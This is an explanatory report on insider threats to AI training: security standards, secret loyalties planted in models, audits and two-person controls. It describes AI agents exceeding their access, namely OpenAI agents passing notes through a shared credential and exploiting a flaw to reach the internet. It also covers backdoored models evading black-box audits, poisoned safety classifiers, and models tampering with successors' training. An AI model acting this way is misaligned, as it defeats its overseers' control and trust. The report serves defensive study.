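RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. At level 3, the company reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires more than one person to authorize sensitive actions, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Staff who work with the weights use software that makes copying them difficult.

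RAND's security levels concern only the theft of weights. RAND excluded the protection of a model's integrity from its study and left training-data poisoning off its list of 38 attack methods. Some of the measures would still help, such as Level 3's frequent comparison of systems with a known good configuration, which could reveal altered training software. But a company could take all of these measures without checking any rewards.

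The experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about the remedies. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. At the top two levels, the experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five further levels for protecting the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which an insider can give away in a short conversation. Like RAND's earlier levels, these protect against disclosure but do not address integrity.

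*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a US national programme to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5 that make integrity an explicit goal and treat the data going into a model as something an attacker could poison. Only tested and signed code would be allowed to run on the systems that hold the weights, and two people would have to authorize critical operations on protected models. The draft also sets five tiers of vetting for staff. Only those at the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs.

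The draft would severely restrict distributed training because it limits how much data can leave each protected site over a network and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest distributed reinforcement learning that uses such media to synchronize gradients once a day. At the speed of Alibaba's 32-GPU test, the learner would make about 236 updates in a day. That is far more staleness than RollArt or Beam works with, so training across sites would need a substantially different method.

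Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet people well enough at this level without government help. Their first draft describes what a company could build by 2028 or 2029, so it isn't evidence of what any laboratory does now.

### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as amended in May 2025, set a security standard for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. The standard covers theft of the weights by criminals, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Many of the people best placed to alter a training run are therefore excluded. Anthropic also introduced two-party authorization for access to weights that month. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, came with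 a roadmap. Its goals include keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Such records could help detect sabotage and steering, but Anthropic presented the roadmap as public goals, not binding commitments.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security at roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. RAND's definitions include insiders only from level 3 up, so the framework's recommendations cover them only at the AI research thresholds. The framework's security levels are meant to prevent theft of weights, so they do not guarantee protection against tampering.

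OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, organizes its security requirements by type of control, including least privilege, layered defences and outside audits. It does not define their scope by type of insider, so it is difficult to tell how much access an employee could have before the protections stop applying. Its requirements for secure software development provide some integrity protection. OpenAI's safeguards after the 2026 containment failures cover agents more extensively, but mostly address what a model might do from inside its sandbox.

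Companies revise these frameworks often, and their internal controls may be stronger than their promises. But if a promise covers only theft, outsiders cannot conclude from it that one employee could not secretly change a model.

### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that such loyalties could help a small group seize power, especially if the leaders of an AI company or a government could install them. Some premises of their argument have much better evidence than others.

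Making a model secretly loyal requires sufficient access, and the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies company leaders and states as the most concerning actors. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure, use models without the usual refusals, and bypass security and monitoring requirements. The author also expects several states to have covert insider access to frontier companies by the time AI research is automated. These are judgments about motive and opportunity, and no such case is public.

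A frontier run involves many teams, so one person would have to get a change past the people who prepare data, train the model and test it. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone researcher could succeed. It applies less to a leader who can grant exceptions to the rules, and it will get weaker if AI agents replace the staff who would have noticed the change.

The hidden change must then survive training, which backdoors can do. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and training against the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. In Zhang's experiments, described earlier, clean reinforcement learning could even strengthen a backdoor.

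A secret loyalty may be harder to preserve than a backdoor because it has to guide the model in varied situations. Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician by encouraging extreme acts, but only with users who showed certain views. The models learned a simple backdoor almost completely from fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took much longer to learn and appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations where it was meant to. It is uncertain whether the loyalty would survive weeks of further reinforcement learning, but it would not have to if an insider added it near the end of training.

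Tests must also miss the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger tested this directly. They gave auditors different amounts of information and let them talk to the models, but not see the weights or the training data. When the auditors did not know whom the model favoured, five standard methods exposed nothing in 1,350 answers from the three main models. When they knew the politician's name, the most successful method was to ask the model directly, which worked in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. An automated auditor called Petri could not reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones unless it had more information than a real auditor probably would.

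The 1,350 answers came from only ten handwritten prompts per method at each level of knowledge, so better questions might have found something. More importantly, a developer can do more than ask questions. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of the training conversations, and it identified poisoned examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, although its precision fell as the poison was diluted further. They also cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors could recover a hidden objective by examining the model's internals, while direct questions failed every time.

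These better methods need access to the data or the weights, and an insider may control that access. The longer version of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker inside the training pipeline could compromise the monitor too. It cites a study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. The premise is therefore strong for outside auditors who can only question a model, but weaker for a developer whose data reviewers and monitors the suspect doesn't control.

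The final premise is that models can pass a loyalty on to their successors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which loyal models automate AI research and do this by tampering with their own training pipelines. The effects of a single act by an insider could then outlast both the person's employment and the original weights. In the study by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Claude wrote harmful training data that passed screening, which makes part of this plausible.

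Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole sequence. Forethought describes loyalties by how widely they activate and what range of actions the model can choose. To pass on its loyalty, a model would need a broad one, because it would have to recognize a chance to influence its successor during ordinary engineering work and then decide what to do. The models Lamerton and Roger built responded only in one kind of political conversation. A developer can also interrupt this inheritance by keeping older models and independently checked data for comparison, provided the loyal model can't alter them.

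*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, describes a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a deployed model can give one person special weight. It does not establish a secret loyalty, because that requires someone to have intended it, and people outside the company found the behaviour. Forethought describes its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) as a rough research note with uncertain conclusions. The claims about access and weak outside audits are currently better supported than the claim about inheritance, which is mostly a forecast.

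### Controls on people, and their cost

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author accepts it. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would knowingly accept a harmful change. If the system assigns reviewers at random, the chance that both author and reviewer are dishonest is about one in a million. This estimate fails if authors choose their own reviewers, because two people working together can choose each other. It also fails if reviewers approve changes without reading them.

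The main drawback of requiring a second person's approval is delay. If a run the size of Reflection's stopped for half an hour while an engineer looked for an approver, its roughly 10,500 GPUs would lose about 5,250 GPU-hours. An operator can let one person make emergency changes, with an automatic alert and a review the same day. But an insider could then create an emergency to avoid needing approval, so the operator should limit emergency changes to actions such as stopping a job or restoring an approved version.

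Under least privilege, people and programs get only the access their current work requires. For instance, a researcher can read the results of a run without being able to edit its rewards. These limits especially slow exploratory research, because researchers often don't know in advance which data they will need. RAND argues that well-designed interfaces reduce this conflict between security and research. A researcher who can run approved experiments on the weights through an interface may never need permission to copy or change them.

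Logs help only if an insider can't rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, every entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the operator regularly sends the newest one to a system that the infrastructure team cannot change. Such a log takes little computing time and hardly slows researchers. Most of the effort goes into reading it and making sure that the recording software captures every important action, because hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

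Reproducible configurations let a second team rebuild the training software and settings from reviewed files and compare the result with what is running. A difference means someone made a change outside the approved route. Researchers can no longer fix problems directly on a machine, and they have to record small experiments they might have preferred to try informally. However, these records also make results easier to repeat and bugs easier to find.

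Separation of duties divides the work so that the person who supplies the data cannot also change the reward or approve the model's release. An insider who poisoned the tasks would still face a grader and final tests that other people control. This is probably the most disruptive of these controls in reinforcement learning, because the same researcher often writes both a task and its grader, then improves them after watching the policy attempt the task. A laboratory could let researchers keep working this way on small models and require separate approval only when an environment is used to train a model that the laboratory may release.

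These controls protect a company from its leaders or its security team only if neither group can waive them alone. RAND's level 4 calls for a security team with the authority to resist pressure from other parts of the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access to their internal work. An outside evaluator who received the newest hash of each log could at least tell if someone had later altered the earlier entries.

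### When the insider is an AI agent

An AI agent fits the definition of an insider if it uses access it was given in a way its operator did not authorize, even if it has no human motive. OpenAI's agents misused legitimate access when they left one another notes using the package service's shared credential. They acted more like intruders when they exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, because nobody had given them internet access. An agent that accidentally writes a faulty grader is neither an insider nor an intruder, like an engineer who makes a careless mistake.

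Agents that write a laboratory's own software have much wider access than a policy in a sandbox. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. That figure measures who wrote the code, not who approved it, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. But people cannot read everything closely when agents produce most of the code, so it is tempting to have another agent review it.

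If the author and the reviewer are copies of one model, both approvals come from the same weights. A second copy can still be useful because it starts without the first one's working notes and may notice a slip that the author overlooked. Copies also don't always make the same choice, as the refusals by some of OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face attack showed.

Copies of a model that share weights also share its weaknesses. If training has taught the model to overlook a certain kind of flaw, both copies may overlook it, and if someone has planted a backdoor, both have it. Suppose a model would accept a particular harmful change 5 percent of the time. Two independent reviewers would both accept it 0.25 percent of the time. If the copies always fail together, the rate stays at 5 percent however many review the change. The real figure for copies of a model is probably in between, and a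 laboratory could estimate it by inserting known faults into test changes and counting how often both reviewers miss them. This test would not measure the effect of a backdoor, because the testers do not know what activates it.

The usual checks on employees work poorly on AI models. The draft standard for level 5 relies on interviews with staff and their references. The closest equivalent for a model is an audit, and Lamerton and Roger found that a model with a narrow loyalty could pass one easily. Dismissal and lawsuits, which ByteDance used, do not deter software. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to help, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

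The second party that approves a change should be unlikely to share its author's faults. A model from another developer is a better reviewer than a second copy of the model that wrote the change, though models trained on similar data, or on each other's output, may still share weaknesses. Ordinary software can verify some properties without judgment, such as whether a change touches a grader or whether a rebuilt program matches the running one. Human approval is most valuable for the small share of changes that affect rewards, permissions, logs, monitors or the release of weights. If agents submitted 1,000 changes a day and 2 percent fell into these categories, people would have 20 to read carefully. People would also need to approve the list of protected categories, because an agent that could edit it could exempt its own work.
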